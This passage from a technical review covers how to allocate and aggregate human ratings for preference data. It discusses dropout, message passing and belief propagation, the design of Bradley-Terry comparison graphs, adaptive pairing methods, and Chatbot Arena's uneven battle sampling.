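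Both methods need someone to do the extra work. On-request allocation by itself only spreads the remaining effort more evenly. A developer can pay for more ratings, while a course has to find volunteers. Badea and Popescu's own system lets students earn points by reviewing and bid those points for extra reviews in a later phase.

### What dropout does to accuracy

RRB's results are about fairness, and better balance doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate. Ohashi's thesis left the effect of dropout on accuracy to future work, and Ohashi, Shimizu and Yoshikawa (2022) again studied allocations fixed in advance.

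In Ohashi's simulated classes, the average of three ratings had a typical error of 0.53 points. By a rough calculation for simple averaging, 20 percent random dropout raises the error to 0.62 among outputs that keep at least one rating. Spreading the surviving ratings as evenly as possible, so that every output has two or three, would lower it only to 0.60. Most of the increase comes from having fewer ratings, so replacing lost ratings matters more than evening out those that remain. The exceptions are outputs left with no ratings, which are rare under independent dropout but make up a fifth of the total in the example where whole teams leave.

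In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, Raman and Joachims (2014) came closest to testing dropout with real grades. They created 20 smaller data sets by removing some of the reviewers, and in a separate experiment they reduced the number of assignments each reviewer graded. Accuracy declined gradually in both cases. This is reassuring about moderate random losses, but they did not set out to compare allocation methods under dropout.

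### Filling in missing labels

If a developer can't replace the missing ratings, they can try to predict what the absent raters would have said. Dropout changes who votes on each output. If raters A, B and C judge one output and C, D and E judge another, a difference between the majority votes may come from the raters rather than the outputs. Predicting the missing labels lets the developer compare both outputs using the same panel.

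In *QuMAB*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict each rater's labels. The network represents each rater by a small set of learned numbers, called a query, which determines how much each part of an image or video counts in the prediction. The network also shares information between queries, so its predictions for a rater with few labels draw on what it has learned about the others.

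The researchers tested the method on two data sets. In one, ten people each judged 4,300 city photographs on qualities such as happiness and safety. In the other, 13 people labelled emotions in 5,207 video clips, with about five labels per clip. The researchers deleted labels at random and compared a majority vote on the remaining labels with a vote that included the predicted ones. Since neither task has a right answer, they used the majority vote of the original labels as the reference. The figures are the percentage of combined labels that agreed with it.

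| Labels deleted | Photos (happiness): remaining labels | Photos: with predictions | Videos: remaining labels | Videos: with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97 | 98 | 85 | 89 |
| 30% | 94 | 97 | 85 | 92 |
| 40% | 92 | 95 | 81 | 88 |

Predictions helped more on the videos, probably because each video had fewer labels to begin with. Deleting 40 percent of the labels leaves about six per photo but only three per video. The video results must contain some noise, since the vote with predictions agreed more often after 30 percent of the labels were deleted than after 20 percent.

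The test also overstates how well the method would work in a project with real dropout. The network learned from the full training set, in which every rater had labelled hundreds or thousands of items, and only the test labels were missing. A rater who leaves early provides far fewer examples. In a separate experiment on sparse data, removing 40 percent of the labels reduced the network's accuracy at predicting individual raters' video labels from 84 to 66 percent.

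The same team's other method, *SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025), fills gaps in the training data. It trains one model per rater and replaces a rater's missing label with a weighted mixture of what the other raters' models predict. Each model's weight depends on how often its rater has agreed with the absent one, corrected for chance agreement. If the mixture clearly favours one answer, the method fills in that answer as the missing label and recalculates the weights. With 40 percent of the video labels deleted, this raised the accuracy of the best of three model designs from 73 to 80 percent.

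That figure measures how well the models predict individual raters, not whether the combined labels became more accurate. A substituted label also contains less new information than a real one because it comes from the other raters' answers, so counting it as a full extra vote would overstate how certain the result is. The method also requires raters to have judged some of the same items, since otherwise there is no record of how often they agree.

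### When dropout is not random

All the calculations and tests above assume that the missing ratings are a random sample. If dropout depends on a rater's severity or on the output, it does more harm, because the remaining ratings are biased as well as fewer.

Suppose half the raters in a pool are harsh and score one point too low, and half are lenient and score one point too high. An output worth 3.0 gets 2 from a harsh rater and 4 from a lenient one, so its expected average is 3.0. If half the harsh raters leave, two thirds of the remaining raters are lenient, and the expected average rises to 3.33. If the project finishes rating each batch of outputs before starting the next, outputs rated after the departures will score a third of a point higher on average than equally good ones rated before. More ratings from the same pool won't remove the difference.

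When harsh raters drop out, the resulting bias is smaller if each rater is given the output with the fewest ratings so far and all outputs are available from the start. Every output then gets its first rating before any gets its second, so the departures raise the later ratings of all outputs about equally and don't change the expected ranking. Correcting for rater severity can also help if the raters are still connected through shared outputs. Preference labels avoid this bias because a rater's severity applies to both outputs in a comparison and cancels out.

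Replacing raters who drop out with similar ones can leave the aggregated labels wrong if people abandon the hard comparisons. Suppose answer X is polished but wrong, and answer Y is plain but correct. Of ten raters, six would check the facts and choose Y, while four would go by style and choose X, so Y should win by six votes to four. But checking takes time, and if half the checkers give up, X wins by four votes to three. Reissuing the abandoned tasks to similar raters doesn't help, because half the new checkers will also give up. Y's expected share of the completed votes stays at 43 percent, so collecting more votes only makes the wrong result more certain. A short deadline alone can cause this kind of dropout. A developer can also cause it by removing raters who disagree with the majority, if the careful raters are in the minority.

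Hard outputs caused this kind of trouble in CrowdGrader. Some students couldn't compile or run the code they were supposed to review. At first they had to enter a grade to get credit, and they entered very low ones, which de Alfaro and Shavlovsky identify as the largest source of disagreement in the grades. The researchers then let students decline a review and still get credit if they explained why. No more than 1 percent of submissions were declined by all their reviewers, and instructors graded those. Most were incomplete and didn't work, so leaving them out would have removed mainly bad submissions from the data.

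A paid project can adopt the same arrangement by paying for declined tasks, recording the reasons and sending outputs that several people decline to a specialist. The record also shows whether raters abandon certain outputs more often than others, which is worth checking before using a method such as QuMAB to fill in the missing labels. QuMAB was tested on data with labels deleted at random. If careful raters tend to abandon certain comparisons, a model that learns only from completed ratings has few examples of how they judge those comparisons.

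## Random regular allocation for yes-or-no labels

The case for allocating numerical scores at random rests on simulations, but for labels with only two possible values there is also a proof. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) study a plan in which every task gets the same number of ratings, every rater gets the same workload, and assignments are otherwise random. They prove that this plan, combined with a method for weighting the raters, needs at most a constant multiple of the ratings that the best possible plan would need. Preference labels have the right form for this result because raters answer a yes-or-no question, whether the first response is better than the second. But the constant is large, and the proof makes assumptions about raters and tasks that preference data often violate.

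### One number per rater

In the model, each task has a true answer of +1 or −1, and each rater has a personal probability p of being right, which is the same on every task:

```
answer of rater j on task i  =   t_i   with probability p_j
                                −t_i   with probability 1 − p_j
```

A rater with p = 1 is always right, and one with p = 0.5 guesses. Raters make errors independently of one another. The relevant measure of the crowd as a whole is its quality q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters.

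| Crowd | Average accuracy | q |
|---|---|---|
| One rater in five is always right, the rest guess | 60% | 0.20 |
| Everyone is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.04 |
| Everyone is right 72.4% of the time | 72.4% | 0.20 |

The first two crowds are equally accurate on average, but the first has five times the quality because it contains excellent raters whose answers could be given more weight. Squaring also gives the highest quality score to a rater who is always wrong, since reversing that rater's answers makes them all correct. The model therefore also requires average accuracy to be above one half, because otherwise nobody could tell a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong.

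### Drawing the graph

The organiser chooses the number of ratings per task, ℓ, and the workload, r. Labelling m tasks then requires mℓ/r raters. For example, 1,000 pairs of responses with five ratings per pair and a workload of 20 require 250 raters.

A program draws the allocation graph by giving each task ℓ loose ends and each rater r loose ends, shuffling one set and joining the two sets in order. This produces a random regular graph ("regular" because every task has ℓ lines and every rater has r). Occasionally the program joins a rater to the same task twice. The expected number of repeats is about (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)/2, however many tasks there are. In the example, that is about 38 of the 5,000 ratings, and the organiser can swap the repeats with other assignments.

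Random graphs of this kind contain few short loops. A path from one task to its raters, then to their other tasks, and then to the raters of those tasks rarely returns to a rater already visited. The evidence about each rater therefore comes from different people, whereas in a closed group the same few raters would be evaluated against one another.

### One round by hand

The aggregation method, called message passing, weights raters by how well they agree with others. Every rater starts with a weight of about 1, and each round has two steps:

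1. For each task and each of its raters, add up the other raters' answers, multiplied by their weights. A positive total means that the others lean towards +1.
2. For each rater and each of the rater's tasks, take the rater's other tasks, multiply the rater's answer on each by the total from step 1, and add up the results. This is the rater's new weight on that task.

After the last round, the label is the sign of the weighted sum of all the answers to the task.

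Suppose raters A, B and C judge pair 1. A answers +1 and B and C answer −1, so a majority vote gives −1. Each of these raters also judged two other pairs, and two further raters judged each of those pairs. With all weights starting at 1, the first round goes as follows.

| Rater | Other pair | Rater's answer | The two others' answers | Total of the others | Answer × total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
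| A | 2 | +1 | +1, +1 | +2 | +2 |
| A | 3 | −1 | −1, −1 | −2 | +2 |
| B | 4 | +1 | +1, +1 | +2 | +2 |
| B | 5 | +1 | −1, −1 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 6 | −1 | −1, +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | +1 | +1, +1 | +2 | +2 |

The new weights are 4 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The weighted sum for pair 1 is (+1 × 4) + (−1 × 0) + (−1 × 2) = +2, so the label changes to +1. A second round would also weight the raters of pairs 2 to 7 by their own records.

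The method calculates a rater's weight on pair 1 without using their answer to pair 1, so no answer can affect its own weight. Otherwise, the calculation is a standard way to find the dominant pattern in a table of numbers. A rater who disagrees with the others more than half the time gets a negative weight, and the method counts their votes as votes for the opposite answer.

### The theorem

Karger and colleagues prove that, with a random regular graph and enough rounds of message passing, the average share of wrong labels is at most

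```
e^(−ℓq / 2σ²)  +  a term that vanishes as the number of tasks grows

where σ² approaches  (3 + 1/(q(r − 1))) × s/(s − 1)
and   s = q²(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)
```

The error falls exponentially in ℓq, the number of ratings per task times the quality of the crowd. A larger workload also lowers the error, because it reveals more about each rater, but this gain is limited because σ² never drops below 3. The proof assumes that average accuracy exceeds one half, that all raters finish their batches, and that s is greater than 1.

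If the last condition fails and s is below 1, the answers contain too little information about which raters are reliable, and each further round adds more noise than signal. Majority vote is then the better choice. For a crowd with q = 0.2, meeting the condition requires (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) to exceed 25. Each rater must therefore judge at least eight tasks if each task gets five ratings, or at least 14 if each task gets three.

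Simulations and a small experiment roughly agree with this threshold. In a simulation with 1,000 tasks, q = 0.3 and a workload equal to the number of ratings per task, the predicted threshold was 4.3 ratings per task, and message passing overtook majority voting at five. The researchers also paid 28 people on Mechanical Turk to answer 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third. They estimated q at 0.175, which put the threshold at about five ratings per task, but message passing became more accurate than majority voting only at around eight.

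No fixed allocation can make the error fall faster than exponentially in ℓq for every crowd. Suppose a share q of the raters is always right, the rest guess, and the developer knows which raters are which. A task judged only by guessers must still be decided by a coin flip. This happens with probability (1 − q)^ℓ, so the error is at least ½(1 − q)^ℓ. Giving some tasks more ratings and others fewer only raises the average error. This limit holds for any workload and any method of aggregation.

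### One reliable rater in five

In the crowd where one rater in five is always right and the rest guess, a majority vote gives every answer the same weight, as if each were 60 percent reliable. The lowest possible error is that of a developer who knows which raters guess.

| Ratings per task | Error of majority vote | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 16% |
| 15 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 15% | 0.2% |

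Majority voting needs about 130 ratings per task to reduce the error to 1 percent, while the developer with perfect knowledge needs 18. The gap widens as the proportion of reliable raters, q, falls. With ℓ ratings per task, the correct answer's expected lead in the vote is ℓq, while the random variation in the guesses is about √ℓ, so the number of ratings needed grows in proportion to 1/q². With perfect knowledge, it grows only in proportion to 1/q.

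Majority voting wastes far fewer ratings when raters are equally accurate. If every rater is right 72.4 percent of the time, q is again 0.2, but a little over 20 ratings are enough for a 1 percent error. Weighting the raters is more useful when their accuracy varies.

The constants in the theorem are too large to show this advantage at realistic sizes. For an error of ε, Karger and colleagues guarantee that (32/q) × ln(2/ε) ratings per task suffice if the workload is at least 1 + 1/q. With q = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is 848 ratings, more than six times what majority voting needs. Their lower limit, ln(1/2ε)/(2q), is about 10. Even the sharpest form of the bound, with unlimited tasks and workload, gives 138. At this error rate, the guarantee requires fewer ratings than majority voting only if fewer than about 3 percent of raters are reliable. The formula also requires trillions of tasks, although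 the simulations show the predicted exponential decline in error with 1,000.

The theorem describes how the required number of ratings grows as the crowd gets worse, and the simulations provide the evidence that message passing saves ratings in practice. Neither gives a developer the right number of ratings for a particular project, because that depends on q. If q is unknown, Karger and colleagues suggest first assuming that it is one half and labelling all tasks twice, with two separate allocations. If the two sets of labels agree on nearly every task, the developer stops. Otherwise, the developer halves the assumed q and repeats the process with more ratings.

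The theory also helps in choosing where to recruit raters, because the cost of a given accuracy is proportional to the price per rating divided by q. A crowd with q = 0.5 at 20 cents per rating is better value than one with q = 0.2 at 10 cents, and mixing the two would cost more than using the first alone. Unpaid qualifying questions reduce the cost by raising q. Hiding questions with known answers among the paid ones helps identify good raters, but it can reduce the cost only by a constant factor.

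### Belief propagation

Unlike message passing, belief propagation uses information about how reliability varies in the crowd. It works on the same graph, but the numbers it sends along the lines are probabilities calculated from an assumed distribution of p. In the one-in-five crowd, a rater who is certainly wrong about one task must be a guesser, so belief propagation would give that rater's other answers no weight. Message passing would lower their weight, possibly below zero. Message passing is the special case of belief propagation in which every rater is assumed to be either always right or always wrong.

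Ok, Oh and colleagues (2017) prove in *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* that on random regular graphs, no method can label a larger share of tasks correctly than belief propagation, once the number of tasks is large and each task has enough ratings. This is a stronger guarantee than being within a constant factor of optimal. The theorem doesn't specify how many ratings are enough, which depends on the workload and the crowd. With fewer ratings but still many tasks, they prove that belief propagation does at least as well as both majority voting and message passing. A developer who doesn't know q, and so can't tell which side of the threshold a project is on, can use belief propagation in either case.

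When each rater judges only one task, belief propagation reduces to majority voting, because one answer is not enough to estimate a rater's reliability.

In practice the distribution of p is unknown too. Ok and colleagues estimate it by treating a first set of labels as true, measuring each rater against them, running belief propagation and repeating. In simulations with 200 tasks, two rounds of this method did almost as well as belief propagation given the true distribution. It also came close to the best possible result on the colour comparisons and on a second Mechanical Turk data set, in which 76 people answered 462 questions about which of two events came first. Message passing did poorly on the second set when there were few ratings per question, as expected from the threshold.

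### Fixed against adaptive allocation

The random regular plan is fixed in advance, so every task gets the same number of ratings, even when some have already produced a clear result. Karger and colleagues prove that, for the worst crowd of a given quality q, adaptive allocation changes only the constant factor in the number of ratings needed per task. That number must still grow in proportion to (1/q) × log(1/ε), even if each rater's true reliability becomes known as soon as that rater has finished.

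This result follows from two assumptions. The first is that raters do one batch and never return, so a program can't send more work to the raters who turn out to be good. The second is that all tasks are equally hard, so a divided vote on a task is due only to worse raters or chance.

Crowds with some perfect raters are an exception. The program splits the tasks into groups and gives each whole group to one new rater after another until two of them agree on every task in it. It then accepts their answers and moves to the next group. Two guessers are extremely unlikely to agree on 100 tasks in a row. With 10,000 tasks in groups of 100 and an average of 15 ratings per task, the error in the one-in-five crowd is about two in a million by the paper's formula, compared with at least 1.8 percent for any fixed allocation. The scheme fails if even the best raters make occasional mistakes, because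 two good raters will then rarely agree on a whole group.

*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) keeps the assumption that raters never return but lets tasks differ in difficulty, which reverses the conclusion. If a is the share of perfect raters who would answer +1 to a task, the task's clarity is λ = (2a − 1)². λ is 1 when all perfect raters agree, 0.25 when they split 75 to 25, and about 0.06 (1/16) when they split 62.5 to 37.5.

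The number of ratings a task needs is proportional to 1/λ, so these three kinds of task need ratings in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. A fixed plan is set before anyone knows which tasks are hard, so it has to give every task 16 units to get the hardest ones right. If the three kinds are equally common, a plan that matched ratings to difficulty would use an average of 7 units per task. Adaptive allocation should therefore reduce the number of ratings by a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3.

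Khetan and Oh's program comes close to this without knowing which tasks are hard. It collects a few ratings for every task on a random regular graph and runs message passing. Tasks with a weighted sum far from zero get their final label. The rest go into another round with more ratings each, and the last round labels all remaining tasks. In a simulation with 1,800 tasks of these three kinds and a crowd in which 30 percent of raters were always right, the fixed plan needed 360 ratings per task to reach an error of 0.2 percent, while the adaptive plan needed 180.

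The accompanying proof is less general than the simulation. It assumes that the program is given the distribution of difficulty and, at every stage, the exact average clarity of the remaining tasks, whereas the simulated program estimated that average from the answers. An adaptive plan also takes longer, because each round has to finish before the next can start.

### Preference labels

When labels record preferences, the raters, their errors and the tasks can all differ from what the model assumes. The colour comparisons in the Mechanical Turk tests have the same form as preference labels, but an instrument can measure the right answer. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how these methods perform on preferences.

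Returning raters mostly make the problem easier. InstructGPT's 40 contractors each worked on hundreds of prompts, which provides plenty of evidence about each person if their work overlaps. With so few raters, the allocation graph is full of short loops, so the proof for message passing no longer applies, but the limit of ½(1 − q)^ℓ for fixed plans still does. Returning raters also let a program send more work to the people it has found reliable, which Karger and colleagues expect to be the source of most of the benefit of adaptive allocation. But if each pair gets only one rating, ℓ − 1 is zero and the raters never overlap, so the labels contain no evidence of who is reliable, no matter how many pairs each person rates.

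Shared errors do more damage, because the weighting methods treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose 40 percent of raters always choose the better response and 60 percent always choose the longer one, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. The second group is right half the time, so its members count as guessers under the model. The crowd's quality is then 0.4, and under the model message passing should do well.

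When 60 percent of raters go by length and 40 percent judge carefully, weighting raters by their agreement with one another makes the labels worse. Raters who go by length agree with each other on every pair but with careful raters on only half, so the agreements and disagreements between the two groups cancel out. After one round, the average weight is therefore proportional to 0.6 for a rater who goes by length and 0.4 for a careful rater. On pairs where the shorter response is better, the wrong answer gets 60 percent of the plain vote but 69 percent of the weighted vote (0.6 × 0.6 against 0.4 × 0.4). Further rounds increase this share because length is the dominant pattern in the answers. If the 60 percent had guessed independently, the same method would have identified the careful raters.

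A habit of choosing whichever response appears first can have the same effect. If all raters see a pair in the same order, those with the habit will agree with one another. The developer can prevent this by randomizing the order separately for each rater, so that the habit produces independent guesses, which the methods can handle.

Karger and colleagues mention that one can define the true answer as what most of the crowd would say. Under this definition, the longer response is correct by default. The definition may suit a developer who wants to predict what typical users will choose, but not one who wants the labels to reward accuracy.

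Pairs with no clear answer are a particular problem for adaptive plans. If perfect raters would split 55 to 45, λ is 0.01, and the pair needs about 100 times as many ratings as a clear one. An adaptive program would use much of its budget on such pairs, finding which response has a slight majority. The useful information for a reward model is the near-even split, which a soft label records after far fewer ratings. A developer who uses an adaptive plan for preferences should therefore cap the ratings per pair and keep the split for pairs that reach the cap.

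Differences in taste also break the assumption that one number describes a rater. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) separate a rater's preferences from the rater's ability in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*. In their example, raters judge whether a photograph shows a person in fashionable clothes. Raters can reasonably disagree about the clothes, but anyone who says yes when there is no person in the picture is wrong. A model with only p treats both kinds of disagreement as error. Someone who consistently prefers short, plain answers in a crowd that likes long ones gets a low weight, however careful they are. If they disagree with the others on more than half of their pairs, message passing gives them a negative weight and counts each of their votes as a vote for the response they rejected.

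## Which pairs of outputs to compare

Message passing and belief propagation estimate each rater's reliability from a given set of tasks. In a preference project, each task is a pair of outputs, and the developer also has to choose which pairs to compare. Eight outputs form 28 possible pairs and 100 outputs form 4,950, so comparing every pair several times soon becomes expensive. The pairs that raters compare form the comparison graph. With 100 outputs, a badly shaped graph can require more than 30 times as many comparisons as a good one to reach the same accuracy.

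### The Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers A to B are e^d to 1, where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose A wins three of four comparisons with B, and B wins three of four with C. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A is then 2.2 ahead of C, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

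Real results are rarely this consistent, so a program searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. The search has no single answer if the graph is in separate pieces. It also never reaches an answer if one output has won all its comparisons, because raising that output's score would always make the results more probable. The general condition for a single answer, which Lester Ford Jr. worked out in 1957, is that however the outputs are split into two sets, some output in each set has beaten an output in the other.

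A comparison gives less information about the gap between two outputs when its result is more predictable. If the better output wins with probability p, the information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched outputs, 0.09 when one output wins 90 percent of the time, and about 0.05 when it wins 95 percent.

### The Laplacian matrix

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how the error in the scores depends on the comparison graph. They assume that the developer fixes the pairs in advance. Their main tool is the graph's Laplacian, a table with one row and one column for each output. If raters compare X with Y and Y with Z, the Laplacian is:

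```
        X    Y    Z
X       1   −1    0
Y      −1    2   −1
Z       0   −1    1
```

Each number on the diagonal counts how many other outputs raters compare with that one, and each −1 marks a pair that they compare.

The eigenvalues of this table show which mistakes in the scores the comparisons would expose. Suppose the estimated scores are wrong in some pattern, scaled so that the squared errors add up to 1. The eigenvalue for that pattern is the sum of the squared errors in the gaps between compared outputs. If X is too high and Z is too low by the same amount, the eigenvalue is 1. If X and Z are both too high by the same amount and Y is too low by twice as much, it is 3. If all three scores are too high by the same amount, it is 0 because the gaps stay the same. A mistake with a small eigenvalue hardly changes the predicted results, so it takes many comparisons to rule out.

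For m outputs and n comparisons, spread evenly over the edges of the graph (the compared pairs), this leads to the formula

```
total squared error  ≈  (σ²/n) × E × (1/λ2 + 1/λ3 + ... + 1/λm)
```

where σ² is the noise in one comparison, E is the number of edges and λ2 to λm are the non-zero eigenvalues. The factor E is there because a design with more edges has fewer comparisons for each one.

### Eight outputs under four designs

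Suppose a developer can pay for 280 comparisons of eight outputs. A path compares each output with the next one in a list, and a cycle also compares the last with the first. A star compares one central output with each of the others.

| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Sum of inverse eigenvalues | E × sum | Worst-measured gap is as accurate as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 7 | 40 | 10.5 | 73.5 | 5.7 direct comparisons |
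| Cycle | 8 | 35 | 5.25 | 42 | 17.5 |
| Star | 7 | 40 | 6.125 | 42.9 | 20 |
| All pairs | 28 | 10 | 0.875 | 24.5 | 40 |

The last column shows where the differences come from. On the path, the gap between the first output and the last is the sum of seven gaps between neighboring outputs, each with its own error. In the star, any two outputs are at most two steps apart. With all pairs, raters compare each pair directly only ten times, but the indirect comparisons through the other six outputs add as much information as 30 more direct comparisons would.

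The path's disadvantage grows with the number of outputs. The table gives the general formulas and the ratio of the number of comparisons each design needs to the number needed when comparing all pairs, for the same total error.

| Design | E × sum for m outputs | 8 outputs | 20 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | (m − 1)(m² − 1)/6 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 33.7 |
| Cycle | m(m² − 1)/12 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
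| Star | (m − 1)³/m | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.98 |
| All pairs | (m − 1)²/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cycle needs slightly fewer comparisons than the star with eight outputs but far more with 100. The number of comparisons needed grows with the cube of the number of outputs, m, for the path and the cycle, but only with the square of m for the star and all pairs. The star never needs more than twice as many comparisons as all pairs.

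Shah and colleagues prove that the error is proportional to these figures when raters state how large the difference between two outputs is, but only conjecture it when raters choose between two outputs. For choices, they prove that the error is of order m²/n for the star and all pairs, which no fixed design can improve on, and between m³/n and m⁴/n for the path. The ranking of the designs therefore doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the outputs are close in quality and there are many comparisons, the usual approximation for maximum likelihood also gives the formula above, with σ² = 4.

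These figures leave out the information the star loses when its central output is much better or worse than the others. If the central output wins 95 percent of the time, each comparison provides only about a fifth as much information as one between equally good outputs. A developer who measures every new model against one old, weak baseline has this problem.

A graph with a single link between two large groups is not much better than a path. Suppose raters compare all pairs within two groups of 50 outputs, plus one pair across the groups. The graph is connected, but by the formula this design needs about 14 times as many comparisons as a design that compares all pairs. If the developer spreads comparisons evenly, only one in 2,451 measures the gap between the groups.

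Good accuracy doesn't require comparing every pair of outputs. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each output with only a few others gives the same order of error if the pairs form an "expander", a graph in which every group of up to half the outputs has many links to the rest. Random regular graphs, in which every output has the same number of randomly chosen opponents, are usually expanders. With k opponents per output in a large graph of this kind, it takes about (k − 1)/(k − 2) times as many comparisons as with all pairs to reach the same accuracy, which is 1.5 times as many with four opponents and about 1.13 times with ten. For 100 outputs, ten opponents each means 500 different pairs instead of 4,950.

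Shah and colleagues also tested graph shapes on Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five designs for comparing circle areas, the ages of people in photographs or distances between cities. Using the answers of five workers at a time, they found that errors were smallest with all pairs and largest with the path. Like the colour comparisons, these tasks have measurable answers, so the results may not apply to matters of taste.

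In preference data, the choice of pairs matters more when each prompt has more outputs. Raters don't normally compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt has a separate comparison graph, and only the reward model connects them. With two outputs per prompt, there is only one pair to compare. With four, a path needs 1.7 times as many comparisons as all pairs to reach the same accuracy, but a rater who ranks all four at once covers all six pairs anyway. The shape of the graph matters far more when ranking language models, because one graph may include hundreds of them.

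### Choosing pairs as results come in

An adaptive program can use early results to avoid comparisons with predictable outcomes. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated eight combinations of pairing and scoring methods on 100 outputs with known true scores. They measured accuracy by the correlation between estimated and true scores. The methods drew on four ideas:

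- Bradley-Terry scores, fitted to random pairs.
- Borda counts, which here means counting each output's wins, over random pairs or all pairs.
- Elo ratings, the chess system that moves a player's rating up or down according to how surprising a result is.
- Swiss tournaments, which pair outputs with similar current scores in each round.

Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses pairs by estimated information instead of similarity of scores. It calculates p(1 − p) for the possible pairs from the current ratings and prioritizes those with the highest values.

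In a first experiment, most methods used around 550 comparisons, while the all-pairs methods used 4,950 and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Only the full Swiss methods consistently beat Bradley-Terry at the smaller budget, and Swiss InfoGain beat even the all-pairs methods. A second experiment used budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and 100 random repetitions. Swiss InfoGain performed best up to about 15,000 comparisons, after which the all-pairs Borda count was clearly better. Bradley-Terry with random pairs outperformed Swiss InfoGain after about 17,500 comparisons and matched the Borda count at about 20,000.

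Swiss InfoGain stopped on its own after an average of just under 2,500 comparisons, so the other methods had used at least six times as many at these crossover points. That is a large reduction if it holds up, but the 2,500 figure is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the method supposedly needed only about 550. The published pseudocode doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it contains no rule for leaving out uninformative pairs.

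The Bradley-Terry baseline was also weak because the researchers started all scores at zero and fitted them with only 20 small adjustments. By a rough calculation for closely matched outputs and 550 comparisons, this moves the scores less than halfway to their best-fitting values. Scores at that stage still resemble a count of wins minus losses, with little correction for the strength of each output's opponents. If every pair has been compared equally often, even fully fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs in the same order as a count of wins. The advantage of the all-pairs Borda count must therefore come from the choice of pairs or the incomplete fit, so it is not evidence against the Bradley-Terry model itself.

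Adaptive pairing can also produce a poor graph. A program that mostly matches outputs with similar scores gradually builds a chain from the worst to the best. This orders neighbours efficiently, but errors in the estimated distance between top and bottom add up along the chain. Swiss InfoGain allows pairs from different score bands, which should help. Starting with random pairs can also help, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that an even split between random and Swiss rounds worked best on average for their mixed method. That mixture still did worse than Bradley-Terry at the smaller budget.

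Choosing pairs with the formula may improve accuracy less with human raters than with simulated ones. The formula ranks the most closely matched pairs as the most informative, but these are the pairs on which people's choices are least stable and differences in taste are most likely to decide the result. The simulation also treated all raters as interchangeable, although a program could choose the rater as well as the pair.

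### A labelling probability for each pair

A developer who already has rough predictions of raters' choices can use them to set the frequency of each comparison before the raters begin. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive the best frequencies for ranking language models. For every prompt and every pair of models, their program decides at random whether to ask for a human label, with the probability

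```
√( effect × variance / (λ × cost) ),   limited to values between α and 1
```

The variance is that of the rater's answer, so it is largest when raters would split evenly. The effect is the square of how strongly the final scores respond to a change in the pair's preference rate. λ scales all the probabilities to fit the budget. The minimum α prevents any pair's probability from becoming tiny. The method weights each label by one divided by its probability, so a tiny probability would produce an enormous weight. Frauen and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the sum of the variances of the models' scores.

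Which pairs get the most labels depends on how the models' scores are defined. If a model's score is its average win rate against all the others, every pair affects the scores equally, and the probability of requesting a label is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers one model's output to the other's. A program that requests labels on 50 percent of prompts for an evenly matched pair would then request them on 30 percent for a pair in which one model wins 90 percent of the time. If the second pair's labels cost four times as much, the rate would fall to 15 percent.

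With their version of Bradley-Terry scores, the same formula gives the lopsided pair more labels, five to three. The method defines the scores as the closest fit to the log-odds of every pair, without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true. It therefore has to measure each pair's log-odds, which are hardest to estimate when one side nearly always wins. Swiss InfoGain selects even matches because it relies on the model to infer the lopsided results from other comparisons. A developer has to decide how far to trust the Bradley-Terry model before choosing between the two rules.

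The measured benefit was small. On simulated data with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000 labels, the rule reduced the mean squared error by about 8 percent for average win rates and 4 percent for Bradley-Terry scores, compared with choosing pairs at random. The error fell by 15 percent for a third score, based on how long a person would stay with each model if they kept switching to ones they preferred. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped in all three cases. The rule also depends on the quality of the predicted preferences, which have to come from earlier data or from a language model acting as judge. Frauen and colleagues suggest choosing some pairs at random to guard against bad predictions.

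### How Chatbot Arena chooses its pairs

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is a public website that began ranking language models in 2023. In each "battle", a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, so the models are the points of the comparison graph and the visitors are the raters.

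The operators of Chatbot Arena proposed an active sampling rule in 2024 that would give priority to pairs with few votes or uncertain results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site didn't follow it. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in few battles. They calculated each model's share of daily battles, using data collected between January and March 2025. The highest daily share for a single model was 34 percent each for Google and OpenAI, 22 percent for xAI, 17.9 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka.

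These are maximums, so they exaggerate the typical difference, and they tend to be higher for companies with more models. Still, the gap is large. If the site had divided battles equally among the 38 public models that Singh and colleagues count as still active, each would have appeared in about 5 percent of battles.

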